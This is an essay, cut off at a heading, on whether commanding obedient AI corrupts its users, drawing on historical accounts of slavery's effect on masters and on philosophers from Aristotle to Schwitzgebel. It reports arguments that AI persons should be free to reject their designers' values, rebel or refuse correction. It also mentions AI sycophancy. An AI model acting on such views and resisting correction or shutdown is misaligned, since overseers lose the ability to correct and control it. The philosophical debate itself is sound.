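# Does commanding obedient AI corrupt the people who command it?

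## The argument and its terms

The corruption argument is the claim that commanding servile AI is objectionable because it corrupts the character of those who command it. Servile AI is AI built to carry out its owner's or user's will, with no standing to refuse or leave. The argument adapts one of the older objections to human slavery. Most condemnations of slavery focus on the slave, whom the master robs of liberty and labour, but Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, and Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, both held that mastery also deforms the master. Douglass blamed "irresponsible power", meaning power over another person that the holder can use without answering to anyone.

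These objections rest on different facts. The complaint on the slave's behalf depends on there being a moral patient, a being that others can wrong. Such a being matters "in its own right, for its own sake", a standard gloss that *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) borrows from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A washing machine does not matter in this way, and if an AI doesn't either, nobody wrongs it by ordering it about. The complaint about masters does not obviously fail if the AI is not a moral patient. If a slaveholder's valet were, unknown to him, an automaton with no inner life, he would still give the same orders, never hear a refusal, and lose his temper with impunity. It is hard to see why his character would turn out any better than if the valet were human.

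The slaveholder in this example, though, believes that the automaton he commands is a man. Someone who dictates to a chatbot usually doesn't believe they are commanding a person, and that belief may be what corrupts the master. So the example shows only that a master could be corrupted even if the servant doesn't suffer. Much of the dispute depends on whether people are also corrupted when they know that the servant is a machine.

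Even if an AI feels nothing, it may still be possible to wrong it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from John Rawls's political conception of the person, on which a person is anyone with the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. An unfeeling AI could then be a person with claims of its own. They do not think that present systems qualify, or that future ones will without deliberate design. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, extend moral consideration to any system with a non-negligible probability of being a moral patient. An owner may therefore not know whether his AI can be wronged. Part of the appeal of the corruption argument is that he can ask what commanding the AI does to him without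 first answering that question.

### The argument from the servant's interests

A larger literature addresses the separate claim that making AI servile wrongs or harms the AI, and much of it responds to the philosopher Steve Petersen. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), Petersen distinguishes servitude from slavery. Slavery forces people to work against their will, whereas an engineer could build a robot that wants to do the work from its first moment. In a 2011 chapter, *Designing People to Serve*, he imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes a person to any specification. If one may make a person with ordinary desires, he reasons, one may make a person with an unusual love of mathematics, then one who loves helping people, and he finds no principled place to stop before the robot that loves folding laundry. He argues that designed desires leave the robot no less free than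 humans, since evolution hardwired human desires too. The robot's owner, in his view, uses it as a means but not as a mere means, because it pursues its own end while it folds. Even if folding laundry makes for a poorer life than sculpting, the robot has no complaint, because making a sculptor instead would have produced somebody else. Petersen adds that if the robot ever reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, it would be wrong to make it carry on.

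Mark Walker, whom Petersen quotes, had called a robot nanny of this kind a "happy slave" that cannot choose its own plan of life. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, develops the autonomy objection most fully. A willing servant wants to serve and wants nothing contrary. All its desires derive from other people's, so it wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's "deferential wife", who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. He argues that an agent so fully devoted to someone else's wishes lacks self-respect and hardly governs itself, and that designing such an agent disrespects its agency. Bales answers the objection that the servant would otherwise not exist by arguing that an act can wrong someone without leaving them worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she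 is in the restroom, because he thinks she should eat better, may do her no harm and still act impermissibly.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, bases his argument on self-respect. He calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, aligned if its goals match human goals, and a person if its moral standing is similar to a human's. He argues that an AI with humanlike standing should be able to reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression. Safe and aligned systems cannot do this, so no AI with that standing should be safe and aligned. He does not object to humble work. He describes a custodian who has cleaned up a student cafeteria since the 1980s and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. A robot could choose that life and keep its self-respect, but it would quit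 if conditions became bad, and it would not give up its motorcycle because a human wanted it. Neither Bales nor Schwitzgebel extends the objection to machines without moral status. Bales says there is presumably no moral concern while AIs lack it, and Schwitzgebel invites anyone who wants safe, aligned AI to build it without whatever grounds humanlike standing. The corruption argument still applies to those machines. It would also apply if Petersen were entirely right, since an owner meets no more opposition from a contented servant than from a wretched one.

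### Five premises

Set out in steps, the corruption argument runs as follows.

1. Holding irresponsible power over beings that must obey tends to produce vices in the holder.
2. The holder's situation and habits produce those vices, not the servant's suffering alone.
3. Commanding servile AI puts people in a relevantly similar situation.
4. The resulting loss of character is a serious harm to them and to those they deal with.
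5. Some available alternative is less corrupting or better overall.

It follows that there is a reason against keeping servile AI.

A vice here means a settled disposition to feel, judge and act badly, and a virtue is a settled disposition to do these things well. A master who no longer notices that he shouts at his servant has a vice, but a single outburst is not enough to make one. The claim about power describes a tendency, in kind masters as well as brutal ones, so a few decent slaveholders do not refute it. The master's irresponsible power puts the servant under what political philosophers call domination, which means being exposed to another person's power to interfere at will, even if that person never uses it. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) observes that a kind master's benevolence is still "the master's choice, not the servant's choice".

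The claim about situation and habits allows the argument to extend from slaves to machines. If masters were corrupted only by learning to ignore the pain in front of them, the argument would not apply to a machine that feels no pain. If they were corrupted mostly by being constantly obeyed, a machine could corrupt people too. Both may have contributed, in which case obedient machines should corrupt people less than slavery did, though we cannot determine how much less from the history of slavery.

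How closely commanding an AI resembles commanding a slave depends a good deal on the machine. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) contains an extreme case, a written constitution for a "subordinate agent" that draws on Aristotle's account of the natural slave. The agent sets no goals of its own, accepts the user as the bearer of "full deliberative reason", and takes part in rational activity by obeying. Current commercial assistants fit the definition of servile AI more loosely, since their makers train them to refuse some requests. Their users also lack most of what surrounded a slaveholder: the whip, the law behind it, and a population that his neighbours despised too. The machine's appearance may also matter. Petersen points out that a laundry robot might be mainly a large bin, and people are unlikely to draw conclusions about human beings from such a machine. They could more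 easily draw them from an assistant that converses fluently.

Loss of character can be a harm in itself or through its effects. If living well consists partly in being good, as Aristotle thought, people corrupted by commanding AI are worse off even if no one else is affected. For those who reject that view, the argument is only as strong as the evidence that commanding AI makes people treat others worse.

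Without the premise about alternatives, the other premises identify a harm but don't support any recommendation. People could do the work themselves, or hire other people, who would then take the orders. They could build AI that may decline, or keep the obedient kind and change how they address it. Each option has drawbacks, and those of disobedience could be severe. Safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, which means that it accepts correction, retraining or shutdown by the people responsible for it. An AI free to refuse anything could refuse these too. The danger grows with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Even Schwitzgebel would set his own policy aside if a safe and aligned superintelligence were the only way to save humanity.

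The conclusion is also stronger if the alternative is "better overall" than if it is only "less corrupting". An alternative that is only less corrupting gives us a pro tanto reason to choose it, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. Bales claims only that his argument provides a reason of this kind. Somebody could accept that obedient machines coarsen their owners a little and still think the cures those machines discover are worth it. To settle the choice, an alternative must be better overall, and showing that it is requires comparing safety, wealth and much else besides character.

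### Three versions

People who say that mastery corrupts may mean that it causes bad conduct later, that it expresses a bad character now, or that it stunts the master's abilities. Petersen replies briefly to each claim, and the replies succeed or fail for different reasons.

The conduct version predicts spillover, a change in how someone treats people that results from how they treat machines. The AI researcher David Levy, whom Petersen quotes, warned that treating robots in suspect ways sends the message that it is acceptable to treat humans the same way. Levy's robots are not sentient, so any duty to treat them well is an indirect duty, one that concerns the robot but that people owe to themselves or to one another. Kant thought of kindness to dogs in this way. Petersen answers that people can tell who wants what, just as they don't conclude that everyone likes haggis because some people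 do, and that education could deal with any remaining confusion. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes the worry as a slippery slope and this answer as persuasive. The answer works against the mistaken belief that waiters enjoy fetching as robots do, but not against a habit, because a man can know that the waiter is not a robot and still snap his fingers at him. Finding out whether people acquire such habits from machines requires experiments.

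On the expressive version, someone who relishes unanswerable command already has something wrong with him, so the argument requires no prediction about how he will treat other people. Schwitzgebel lists one objection of this type, that designers exhibit the vice of manipulativeness when they create servile beings. Petersen dismisses an appeal to virtue as "suspiciously ad hoc", because calling the design of servants bad on the ground that it is vicious doesn't explain why it is vicious. His demand for an explanation is fair, and it is hardest to meet where the AI is not a moral patient, since the usual explanations of the vice involve a victim. The expressive version also fits the five premises awkwardly. On those premises power produces vices, but a person may already have a taste for domination and merely indulge it with the machine. An expressive argument has to replace the causal claim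 with a claim about what it is to enjoy, or even accept, the position of master.

In the stunting version, the master need not be wicked. He may be courteous to everyone and still lose the ability to do things for himself, to bear contradiction, or to notice when he is wrong. The most serious loss would be practical wisdom, the ability to see a situation truly and judge what it calls for, which Aristotle thought every virtue needs. AI systems add the hazard of sycophancy, their tendency to agree with and flatter their users. Petersen considers the fear that people will grow "soft and spoiled" and replies that, if hard labour is good for its own sake, they should be washing clothes in a stream by beating them with rocks. His reply answers the worry about labour, but an obedient AI, unlike a washing machine, can also take over deliberation. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that people who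 lose their autonomy to AI would become "more akin to a slave", living under someone else's control. The stunted master has not gone that far, since he still gives the orders, but he grows less able to tell whether they are good ones. Better manners toward the machine would not help him, though they might well prevent the habits that the conduct version predicts.

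## What observers of slavery said it did to masters

The claim that unaccountable power produces vices in the person who holds it rests mainly on reports from people who lived among slaveholders. They agree that mastery harms the master but explain the harm differently. Whether an explanation could apply to people who command machines depends on what the servant must be or do for the harm to occur.

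### Jefferson on passion, children and liberty

In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, written in 1781 and 1782, Jefferson answers a query about the state's customs and manners by writing almost entirely about slavery (*Query XVIII*). He calls the dealings of master and slave "a perpetual exercise of the most boisterous passions", with despotism on one side and degrading submission on the other. He writes that the master's child is "nursed, educated, and daily exercised in tyranny". By "exercise" he seems to mean training as well as indulgence, so that the master gets better at rage by practising it daily with nobody to stop him.

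Jefferson describes a child who watches his father storm at a slave and then tries out the same airs on smaller slaves. He thinks this follows from human nature, because "man is an imitative animal" and learns everything by copying. He says a father with no other reason to control his temper should do so because his child is in the room, but that this is generally not enough. Imitation therefore spreads the vice to people who never chose to be masters. Jefferson thinks only a "prodigy" could grow up this way with his morals intact.

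Jefferson also thought slavery made masters idle. In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he writes that nobody in a hot country will work if he can force someone else to do the work, and that very few slave owners do any labour. The next query explains why he would mind this so much. In it, he calls those who work the land God's chosen people because they depend on their own soil and industry, whereas people who depend on customers become servile and venal. By that standard, a planter who did no farm work himself had given up the work that keeps people honest, though Jefferson does not say so.

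The last harm is to political belief. Jefferson holds that a nation's liberties have only one firm basis, the people's conviction that liberty is a gift from God and that violating it provokes his anger. He doesn't say how slavery weakens this conviction, but presumably a man who takes away other people's liberty every day cannot go on believing it. Such a man might still want liberty for himself, but he would have lost his best reason for thinking he was entitled to it. Jefferson adds that he trembles for his country, because God is just and the slaves might one day change places with their masters.

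### Montesquieu and Mason

Montesquieu had made a similar charge a generation earlier, but its meaning depends partly on the translation. In the older English translation, *Book XV* of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) describes a master who has "an unlimited authority over his slaves" and so gets used to doing without moral virtue, until he is hasty, severe, voluptuous and cruel. The Cambridge translation, *Book Fifteen* (2024), leaves out unlimited authority here and has the master who "contracts from his slaves all sorts of bad habits". The French is closer to "with his slaves", which puts the blame on their daily dealings. A law restraining masters should help if the cause is unlimited authority, but if the cause is daily dealings, a master who obeyed the law could still pick up the habits. In both versions the change is too gradual for him to notice, so his good opinion of himself is poor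 evidence that he has not changed.

Montesquieu also thought the damage depended on how masters lived. He says that hard-working peoples treat their slaves more kindly, and that the early Romans worked and ate beside theirs. Once slaves became instruments of "luxury and pride", the Romans needed terrible laws to protect themselves, including one that condemned every slave under the roof when a master was murdered. He probably idealised early Rome, but later writers also suggest that sharing the work protects the master's character. He was also an early proponent of machines as the cure, proposing that they could take over the slaves' heaviest labour.

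George Mason of Virginia, a large slaveholder, told the Constitutional Convention on 22 August 1787 that "every master of slaves is born a petty tyrant," according to James Madison's notes, reproduced by House Divided, a history project at Dickinson College. He added that slavery makes the poor despise labour, which extends the harm to whites who owned no slaves. Mason was arguing for a power to stop the import of slaves, and other delegates were unimpressed. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut replied that he had never owned a slave and so could not judge the effects on character, but that if the question was a moral one, they ought to go further and free the slaves already in the country. General Pinckney of South Carolina said that Virginia had more slaves than it wanted and that their value would rise if imports stopped.

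Others shared Mason's views. An essay in Liberty Matters (2022) points out that he was returning to themes Gouverneur Morris had raised two weeks before. Mason's exact words are less certain. *25 August* (Hazzard, 2019) reports the historian Mary Sarah Bilder's view that Madison did not write up the Convention's last three and a half weeks, which began around the date of this speech, until late 1789.

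### Douglass on the Aulds and Captain Anthony

Sophia Auld is the closest this literature has to a before-and-after case. In *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, An American Slave* (1845), Douglass describes arriving as a boy at her house in Baltimore. She had never controlled a slave before, and she had earned her living as a weaver until she married. Douglass thought this steady work had largely protected her from slavery's effects. Cringing pleased other white women but seemed to disturb her. She taught him the alphabet and some short words until her husband Hugh forbade it, saying that reading would make the boy unmanageable and worthless to his master. Douglass writes that "the fatal poison of irresponsible power" then began its work, and that her cheerful eye became "red with rage".

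The word "poison" suggests that exposure to power was enough to corrupt Sophia Auld, but *Chapter VII*, in the Frederick Douglass Papers Project's edition, describes something more like gradual learning. At first she "lacked the depravity" to keep the young Douglass in ignorance, and she needed "some training in the exercise of irresponsible power" before she could treat him as a brute. She stopped his lessons, then adopted her husband's precepts, and finally went further than he did, rushing at the boy in fury to snatch a newspaper out of his hands.

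Ten years later, in *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855), Douglass explained why she went further than her husband had asked. As a boy he had leaned on her lap and loved her son Tommy, and she "knew and felt" that he was human. She could not treat him as property without struggling against her conscience. Once she had stopped teaching him, she had to "justify herself to herself", and having taken that position she could not easily abandon it. Unlike Jefferson's account of temper, this one works through conscience, so a tender-hearted woman has more to explain away than a callous one.

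It also depends on Mrs Auld knowing that the boy was a person. Someone who gives orders to a chatbot and is confident that it feels nothing has nothing to justify. But if he half suspects that it does feel, he is closer to her position, because he has a motive to conclude that it doesn't so that he can carry on.

Douglass also makes a claim about spillover. He says conscience must "stand entire", and that people who break it toward the slave on Sunday will break it toward the master on Monday. Hugh Auld, in his account, lost his own domestic peace. But two details complicate the case. Mrs Auld first did wrong by obeying her husband against her own will. Douglass also grants that his sullen looks, once reading had made him miserable, probably contributed to her harshness.

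Douglass's first master, Captain Anthony, was a man whom power had already shaped. Douglass writes that Anthony was "not by nature worse than other men" and might have been as humane as anyone under the ordinary restraints of a free state. He observes that a slaveholder's temper is constantly tried, but because the slaveholder never bears these trials patiently, they "add nothing to his natural stock of patience". Douglass explains Jefferson's point better than Jefferson did, because he shows why mastery left Anthony impatient. People learn patience when losing their temper would have bad consequences for them, and Anthony faced no such consequences.

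Douglass came to think that some of Anthony's cruelty was policy rather than temper. A young woman once walked twelve miles to Anthony, bleeding from an overseer's beating, and he threatened her with worse and sent her back. Douglass reasoned that an owner who listened to such complaints would soon have to do the overseer's job himself. But when Anthony whipped Esther, a young woman who had disobeyed his order to stop seeing the man she loved, he acted from jealousy and revenge, with no check on him except the possible loss of his property.

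The comparison between town and country suggests that it mattered whether masters had to answer to others. Masters in Baltimore were generally milder than those on the plantations, which Douglass attributes to shame, because neighbours who owned no slaves could hear the screams. But public opinion did not restrain everyone. Mrs Hamilton, who lived directly opposite the Aulds, sat with a cowskin whip beside her and struck two half-starved slaves, Henrietta and Mary, as they went past.

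In December 1850 Douglass gave a series of Sunday lectures in Rochester, New York. In the first, *Slavery and the Slave Power*, he said that the law let a master work, flog, hire out or sell a slave, and in some circumstances kill him, with "perfect impunity". A week later, in *An Antislavery Tocsin*, he answered those who spoke of kind masters by asking how long a slave would stay on the plantation if his master gave up whips and chains and relied on moral and religious influence. He admitted that some masters were less harsh than the law allowed, but said nobody could maintain absolute power over another man without "brutal chastisement and enormous cruelty".

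On that account, the brutality follows from the slave's wish to leave. Petersen's contented laundry robot has no such wish, so its owner would never need a whip, and one of the main ways slavery brutalised people would be missing. Another part of the same lecture applies more readily to AI. Douglass says long connection with slavery had deadened the moral sense of Northerners, most of whom owned no slaves, and he cites the mobs that had recently broken up antislavery meetings in New York and Boston. These people had grown used to slavery without giving the orders or profiting directly.

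### Power in the household

In *Slavery* (1835), the Boston minister William Ellery Channing argued that owning slaves could corrupt anybody. He wrote of tendencies and "not unfailing results", and he said that he judged slaveholders by himself and did not think them especially depraved. Absolute power corrupts everyone to some degree, he argued, because resisting its influence takes extraordinary self-control, the virtue that unaccountable power is least likely to foster. He also thought that mastery feeds the love of power itself, the wish to bend other people to one's will, which a calm man can have as easily as an angry one.

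Channing allows one exception, parenthood. A baby is wholly in its parents' power, but its crying sends the father out to work and keeps the mother awake at night, so one could just as well say the parents are in the baby's power. Love restrains parents where the law does not, though he notes that even they are sometimes cruel in a moment of passion.

Harriet Jacobs, who escaped from slavery in North Carolina, saw the damage chiefly in sexual conduct, which Jefferson leaves out of his query. In *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861) she calls slavery "a curse to the whites as well as to the blacks". She says it makes fathers cruel and sensual and their sons violent and licentious. The daughters hear their parents quarrelling over some slave woman and soon find out why. Jacobs's own master began pursuing her when she was fifteen. She writes that slaveholders talk about their blighted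 cotton but never about the blight on their children's souls. Like Jefferson, she describes children imitating their parents, but in her account they copy the belief that other people's bodies are available to them.

John Stuart Mill extended the charge to husbands. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he describes a boy who grows up believing that, without any merit or effort, he is superior to half the human race. Mill compares him to a hereditary king, and calls the family, under the law of the time, a school of despotism. He also observes that most men want a willing slave rather than a forced one, a wife who gives them her feelings as well as her obedience. Her affection doesn't protect the husband's character. Mill says that even a really superior man nearly always begins to deteriorate when he is habitually "king of his company".

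In that last case, the husband gets worse because the person he talks to most looks up to him and never corrects him. This can happen without anyone being angry, cruel or even idle. Of all these descriptions, it is the closest to a person's dealings with a sycophantic AI. It is also one of the least documented, since Mill offers it as something his readers will recognise. The law also backed the husbands' authority, as it did the slaveholders'.

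### Ohio and Kentucky

Alexis de Tocqueville had something closer to a controlled comparison. In the winter of 1831 he travelled down the Ohio River, which separated the free state of Ohio from the slave state of Kentucky. Soil and climate were much alike on the two banks. In *Democracy in America* (1835) he describes a thinly peopled Kentucky bank, with slaves loitering in half-empty fields, and a busy Ohio bank. Settlers had founded Kentucky about twelve years before Ohio, yet Ohio by then had some 250,000 more people. He concluded that whites in Kentucky had come to regard work as the mark of a slave, while those in Ohio associated it with improving their lives.

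The comparison improves on Jefferson's account, which blamed a warm climate for part of the idleness. It does not isolate slavery, because the two states drew many of their settlers from different places, and Kentucky's land titles were notoriously tangled. Population also measures prosperity and is weak evidence of character. For character, Tocqueville relies on his impressions. He says the Kentuckian cares less for money than for excitement, and loves hunting and fighting. The Southerner's first idea, he says, is that he was born to command, and his first habit is being obeyed without resistance. Tocqueville thinks this makes him hasty and violent, but also easily discouraged if he doesn't succeed at the first attempt. The last trait describes someone weakened by being obeyed.

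### Two replies

Virginia's legislature debated emancipation in the winter of 1831–32, after Nat Turner's slave rebellion. In response, Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, published a long defence of slavery that disputed Jefferson's query. Dew says Jefferson imagines a master who is always in a passion, but masters are often kind to their slaves and have an interest in being so. He argues that if children imitate what they see, they will imitate the kindness too. He describes slaveholders as humane people of elevated feeling, free of the cold, calculating selfishness found elsewhere. He adds that the cruellest masters are those new to slavery, such as Northern gentlemen who marry Southern heiresses.

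Dew is right that children imitate whatever their parents do, so imitation makes them worse only if the parents already behave badly for some other reason. But a child who watches a kind master also learns that kindness to slaves is optional. Dew's evidence also doesn't address the point in dispute, because slaveholders could well have been generous and charming among their equals, as many visitors reported, while behaving quite differently in the slave quarters. Douglass answered such witnesses by imagining the cross-examination of a minister just back from the South, who admits that he stayed with a slaveholder, that slaves waited on him, and that he never spent a night in the quarters.

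The remark about newcomers is a bigger problem for the corruption argument. If mastery corrupts by long practice, newcomers should be the gentlest masters, as Mrs Auld was at first. But a Northerner who has just acquired a plantation might be harsh because he is anxious or in a hurry for profit. Dew gives no figures, and neither does anyone who argued that mastery corrupts.

In March 1775, Edmund Burke warned Parliament that the southern colonists would be especially hard to subdue, because free people who live among slaves are the proudest and most protective of their own freedom. To them freedom is "a kind of rank and privilege" as well as a pleasure. This seems at first to contradict Jefferson. The example of the Virginians who led the Revolution supports Burke's view and counts against any simple claim that slaveholders stop caring about liberty.

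Burke, however, said that the slaveholders' love of liberty had at least as much pride as virtue in it, and he spoke of the "haughtiness of domination". A man who values liberty as a mark of rank needs somebody below him and has no reason to want liberty for everyone. So Burke and Jefferson can both be right, because the slaveholder holds on to his own freedom more fiercely as he stops believing that everyone is entitled to freedom. He may then have little patience with equals who object. Douglass complained that slavery had come to paralyse free citizens' liberties of speech and the press.

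### Weighing the testimony

Much of this testimony was meant to help end slavery. *In the Words of Frederick Douglass* includes an 1845 letter in which he says that only a change in public opinion can abolish slavery, and an 1846 speech in which he explains that he exposes slavery because "to expose it is to kill it". Abolitionists had a motive to stress, and perhaps exaggerate, the harm to masters, because white audiences who would not act for the slaves' sake might act for their own. Douglass was still well placed to observe that harm, since he lived with the Aulds for about seven years and his safety depended on reading their moods.

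The slaveholders who agreed with him can seem like better witnesses because they were testifying against themselves. Senator Charles Sumner used them this way in his 1860 speech *The Barbarism of Slavery*, which cited Mason by name. But Mason gave up very little by admitting the harm, and Jefferson not much more. Jefferson hoped for a total emancipation with the masters' consent, yet he owned more than 600 people over his life and freed only a handful. Most historians now accept that he fathered children with Sally Hemings, one of the people he owned. His conduct is consistent with his theory, since a man corrupted by mastery would be unable to give it up. But if a master who denies the harm and a master who admits it both count as confirmation, nothing could count against the theory.

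A greater difficulty is that the observers never saw command by itself. Slaveholders were also surrounded by impunity, racial contempt and violence, and any of these might have caused most of the harm. The historical cases only partly separate these causes. The Romans Montesquieu described had no doctrine of race like Virginia's, and the husbands Mill described mostly did not use the whip. Mrs Auld seems to have been corrupted even though she did little more violent than snatch newspapers. But all of them had power over a human being whom the law left unprotected, so we need laboratory experiments to separate the effects of power from the rest.

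Modern statistics are of limited help. In *The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (2016), Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen compared survey answers from roughly 40,000 white Southerners with the share of their county's population that was enslaved in 1860. Where that share had been higher, whites expressed more racial resentment and more opposition to affirmative action. The pattern held when the researchers used only the variation in slavery predicted by how well the land suited cotton. It was weaker where farms had adopted tractors early and needed less black labour.

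This study is careful, but it doesn't show whether giving orders made slave owners cruel. Nobody in the survey had owned a slave, and many of them must have descended from people who hadn't either. The study traces their attitudes largely to the decades after emancipation, when local whites had political and economic reasons to keep black workers under control, and to parents who passed those attitudes on. That fits Jefferson's point about imitation fairly well.

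Focusing on slavery's harm to masters is also open to a moral objection. Sumner said that, bad as slavery was for the slave, it was "worse for the Master". That is very hard to accept given Esther's whipping, or Henrietta and Mary fighting off starvation across the street from the Aulds. Dwelling on the master's soul can reduce the slave's suffering to a moral lesson for someone else. It can also suggest that slavery would have been tolerable if masters had stayed kind. Channing guarded against this by giving the "first rank" among slavery's evils to the moral harm done to the slave and discussing the master last. Douglass called himself and Mrs Auld victims of the same evil, but still insisted that he hated slavery, "not its mere incidents", and that being well fed could not make up for it.

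The objection does not apply to commanding a machine that cannot be wronged, because there is no victim to overlook. But if the machine might be a moral patient, the objection applies in full, and an owner who asked only whether his AI was making him a worse person would be overlooking the more important possible harm, which is the harm to the AI.

### The mechanisms

The observers describe at least five ways that being a master could harm a person, and each depends on a different feature of the servant or the situation.

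- Unchecked passion: the master never has to control his temper, or hear that he is wrong, and so loses the ability. This requires provocation and impunity. A machine that misunderstands its instructions can supply the first, and its owner's privacy the second.
- Imitation: children and bystanders copy what they see. It requires an audience, and it spreads good conduct as well as bad.
- Idleness: the master stops working and comes to look down on work. Any servant that does the work will produce the first effect. The contempt may depend on there being a despised class of people who do it.
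- Self-justification: having done wrong, the master talks himself into believing that the servant deserves no better. He must at least suspect that there is someone to wrong.
- Contempt for equals' rights: the master comes to value freedom as his own rank and no longer as everybody's due. This needs a servant in whom he could have recognised an equal.

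## Whether commanding harms a master who wrongs no one

In *False Frankensteins*, the political theorist Andrew Sabl (2001) argues that we should fear "the corruptions involved in owning slaves" rather than becoming the slaves of computers. He calls computers "our perfect slaves" because they carry out exactly the steps we command. The usual moral arguments against slavery do not apply to computers, since they feel no pain and have no will. The computer user's case therefore lets us consider the effect of commanding separately from the effect of wronging a servant.

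Sabl describes a milder corruption than Jefferson and Douglass did. The computer user in his account loses touch with how work gets done and keeps company with something that cannot be his friend, but he does not fly into rages.

### The reviewer's objection

A reviewer for the journal objected that slaveholding's debasing effect on masters cannot be separated from its wrongness. The reviewer argued that rape debases the rapist mainly because of how he treats another human being. Sex with an inflatable doll may also be debasing, but not in that way, and it makes no sense to speak of raping a doll. By the same reasoning, whatever computers do to their owners can't be what slavery did to masters.

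Sabl gives three replies in a footnote. The first is that sex with the doll, like rape, departs from an ideal of sex as involving love or at least respect. That is true, but a person can fall short of an ideal without being debased. People who eat alone fall short of an ideal of dinner as company, and nobody thinks them corrupt. Sabl himself says that this departure is not among the top twenty reasons why rape is bad.

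Sabl next appeals to shame. Nearly everyone who has sex with dolls hides it, and few adults admit that their great ambition is to win video games. But people hide plenty of harmless things, and they openly use computers, the practice he wants to show is debasing.

His last reply is the best. He says one could speak of a man raping a doll if the man struck it and called it misogynist names as he did so, and that there would be cause for social concern if hundreds of millions of men preferred such fantasies. In this case the man's state of mind debases him, so no victim is necessary. But the reply covers only people who imagine a victim, and someone who tells a spreadsheet to add up a column is not pretending to own a slave. People who enjoy abusing humanlike machines raise a separate question about cruelty.

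The reviewer is therefore right about some of the damage that slavery did. Mrs Auld's self-justification, for example, depended on her knowing that the boy was human. But Sabl doesn't have to show that owning computers does all the damage that owning slaves did. A planter who has never picked cotton doesn't know how to pick it, whether he uses slaves, hired hands or a machine. This ignorance, if it is a harm, doesn't require a victim, but it doesn't obviously require slavery either, which is a difficulty for Sabl.

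### Aristotle on giving orders and having friends

Sabl takes from Aristotle the idea that mastery is not much of an accomplishment. In the *Politics*, Aristotle says there may be a science of using slaves, but that it is not "anything great or wonderful", because the master only needs to know how to order what the slave must know how to do. He adds that masters who are able to hand the job to a steward do so, and take up philosophy or politics.

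This supports only part of Sabl's case. Aristotle thinks that giving orders is beneath a free man's attention, but he also calls the slave's work servile and doesn't want the master to learn it. He also makes giving orders sound easier than it sometimes is. A master can judge his cook by eating the dinner, but someone who asks an AI to draft a contract can't tell whether the draft is any good unless he knows something about contracts. So commanding an AI well may require much of the knowledge that the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

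Aristotle holds that friendship requires something in common. In Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that there is no friendship between craftsman and tool, or between master and slave, because the slave is "a living tool and the tool a lifeless slave". He adds that a master can be friends with a slave considered as a human being. The *Politics*, however, describes natural masters and slaves as friends with a common interest, and Lockwood (2007), in *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial?*, counts the conflict as a major inconsistency. A machine with no inner life is an easier case because it is only a lifeless tool, so there is no human being for its owner to befriend.

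But people are not harmed by failing to be friends with their tools. The lack becomes a harm only if the machine takes the place of friends, and Aristotle thought that no one would choose to live without friends, even with wealth and high office. Sabl worried about this in 2001, when the evidence was an animated character that offered help in Microsoft Word. He thought people wanted a machine to be both obedient and good company, and that the two were incompatible. He thought a computer intelligent enough to reason with us would be too intelligent to do mind-numbing tasks without question, unless its makers deliberately left it unable to assert itself. AI assistants have since proved him wrong about this, because they converse fluently and also do tedious tasks such as reformatting a bibliography. The illusion of friendship he warned about is now much more convincing.

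Josiah Ober, a political theorist and historian at Stanford, uses Aristotle to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In a 2021 talk, Ober asks what is wrong with servitude when the master does no harm. He answers that humans flourish by using reason and speech to govern themselves together, with no permanent ruler, and that people who live under a master cannot fully do so. Aristotle believed that constant menial work under orders corrupts the soul. Since he also believed that somebody had to do such work, he invented the category of natural slaves, people whose souls were supposedly too defective for the work to corrupt. Ober says that no such people ever existed but that machines could fill the role. He argues that AI should be "permanently ruled over" and should have a kind of intelligence that being ruled does not harm. If machines ever became intelligent in a truly human way, he adds,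 the moral problem would return.

Ober discusses what servitude does to servants and doesn't ask what permanent command would do to the people in charge, but his account of citizenship suggests an answer. Citizens take turns ruling and being ruled, and they have to learn to bargain and to accept that nobody gets exactly what he wants right away. An owner gets no practice at this from commanding an obedient machine.

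Whether that matters depends on what the owner does with the rest of his day. If the machine frees him to spend his afternoons on the town council, he will get more practice at compromise than before, and Ober's hopes for AI will be justified. Sabl concedes in a footnote that Aristotle might let those who can afford it leave programming to others so they can pursue philosophy or politics, but he observes that few computer users spend their leisure that well.

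### Hegel's lord and bondsman

G. W. F. Hegel makes a more ambitious argument in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), that mastery fails by the master's own standards. He starts from the claim that a self-conscious being exists as such only when another one recognises it. Two such beings meet, each certain of itself but not of the other. Each tries to prove that it is more than a living body by risking its life and seeking the other's death. If one dies, the survivor has nobody left to recognise it. If instead one finds that it cannot give up life, it submits and becomes the bondsman, and the other becomes the lord.

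The bondsman recognises the lord and works for him, so the lord only has to enjoy what the bondsman prepares. But the recognition is "one-sided and unequal". The lord wanted an independent being to confirm his own independence, but the bondsman is dependent, so the lord has no reason to value his opinion. The lord also relies on the bondsman for the things he enjoys and for his position as lord.

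The bondsman, meanwhile, develops through fear and work. The fear of death has shaken his attachment to everything he used to take for granted. He then learns something from his work that the lord never learns, because he has to hold back his desire and shape the thing in front of him instead of consuming it. Hegel calls labour "desire restrained and checked". The thing he shapes lasts, and when he recognises himself in it, he discovers that he has a mind of his own. Hegel insists that the fear and the work are both necessary, and says that a worker who has felt only slight anxiety acquires mere stubbornness.

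Much of this does not apply to a machine that feels nothing. It has not risked its life or submitted out of fear, and it won't discover itself through its work. As Sabl notes, computers will never emancipate themselves, so any change has to come from their users. But the lord's two troubles might still apply to someone who commands a machine.

#### Recognition

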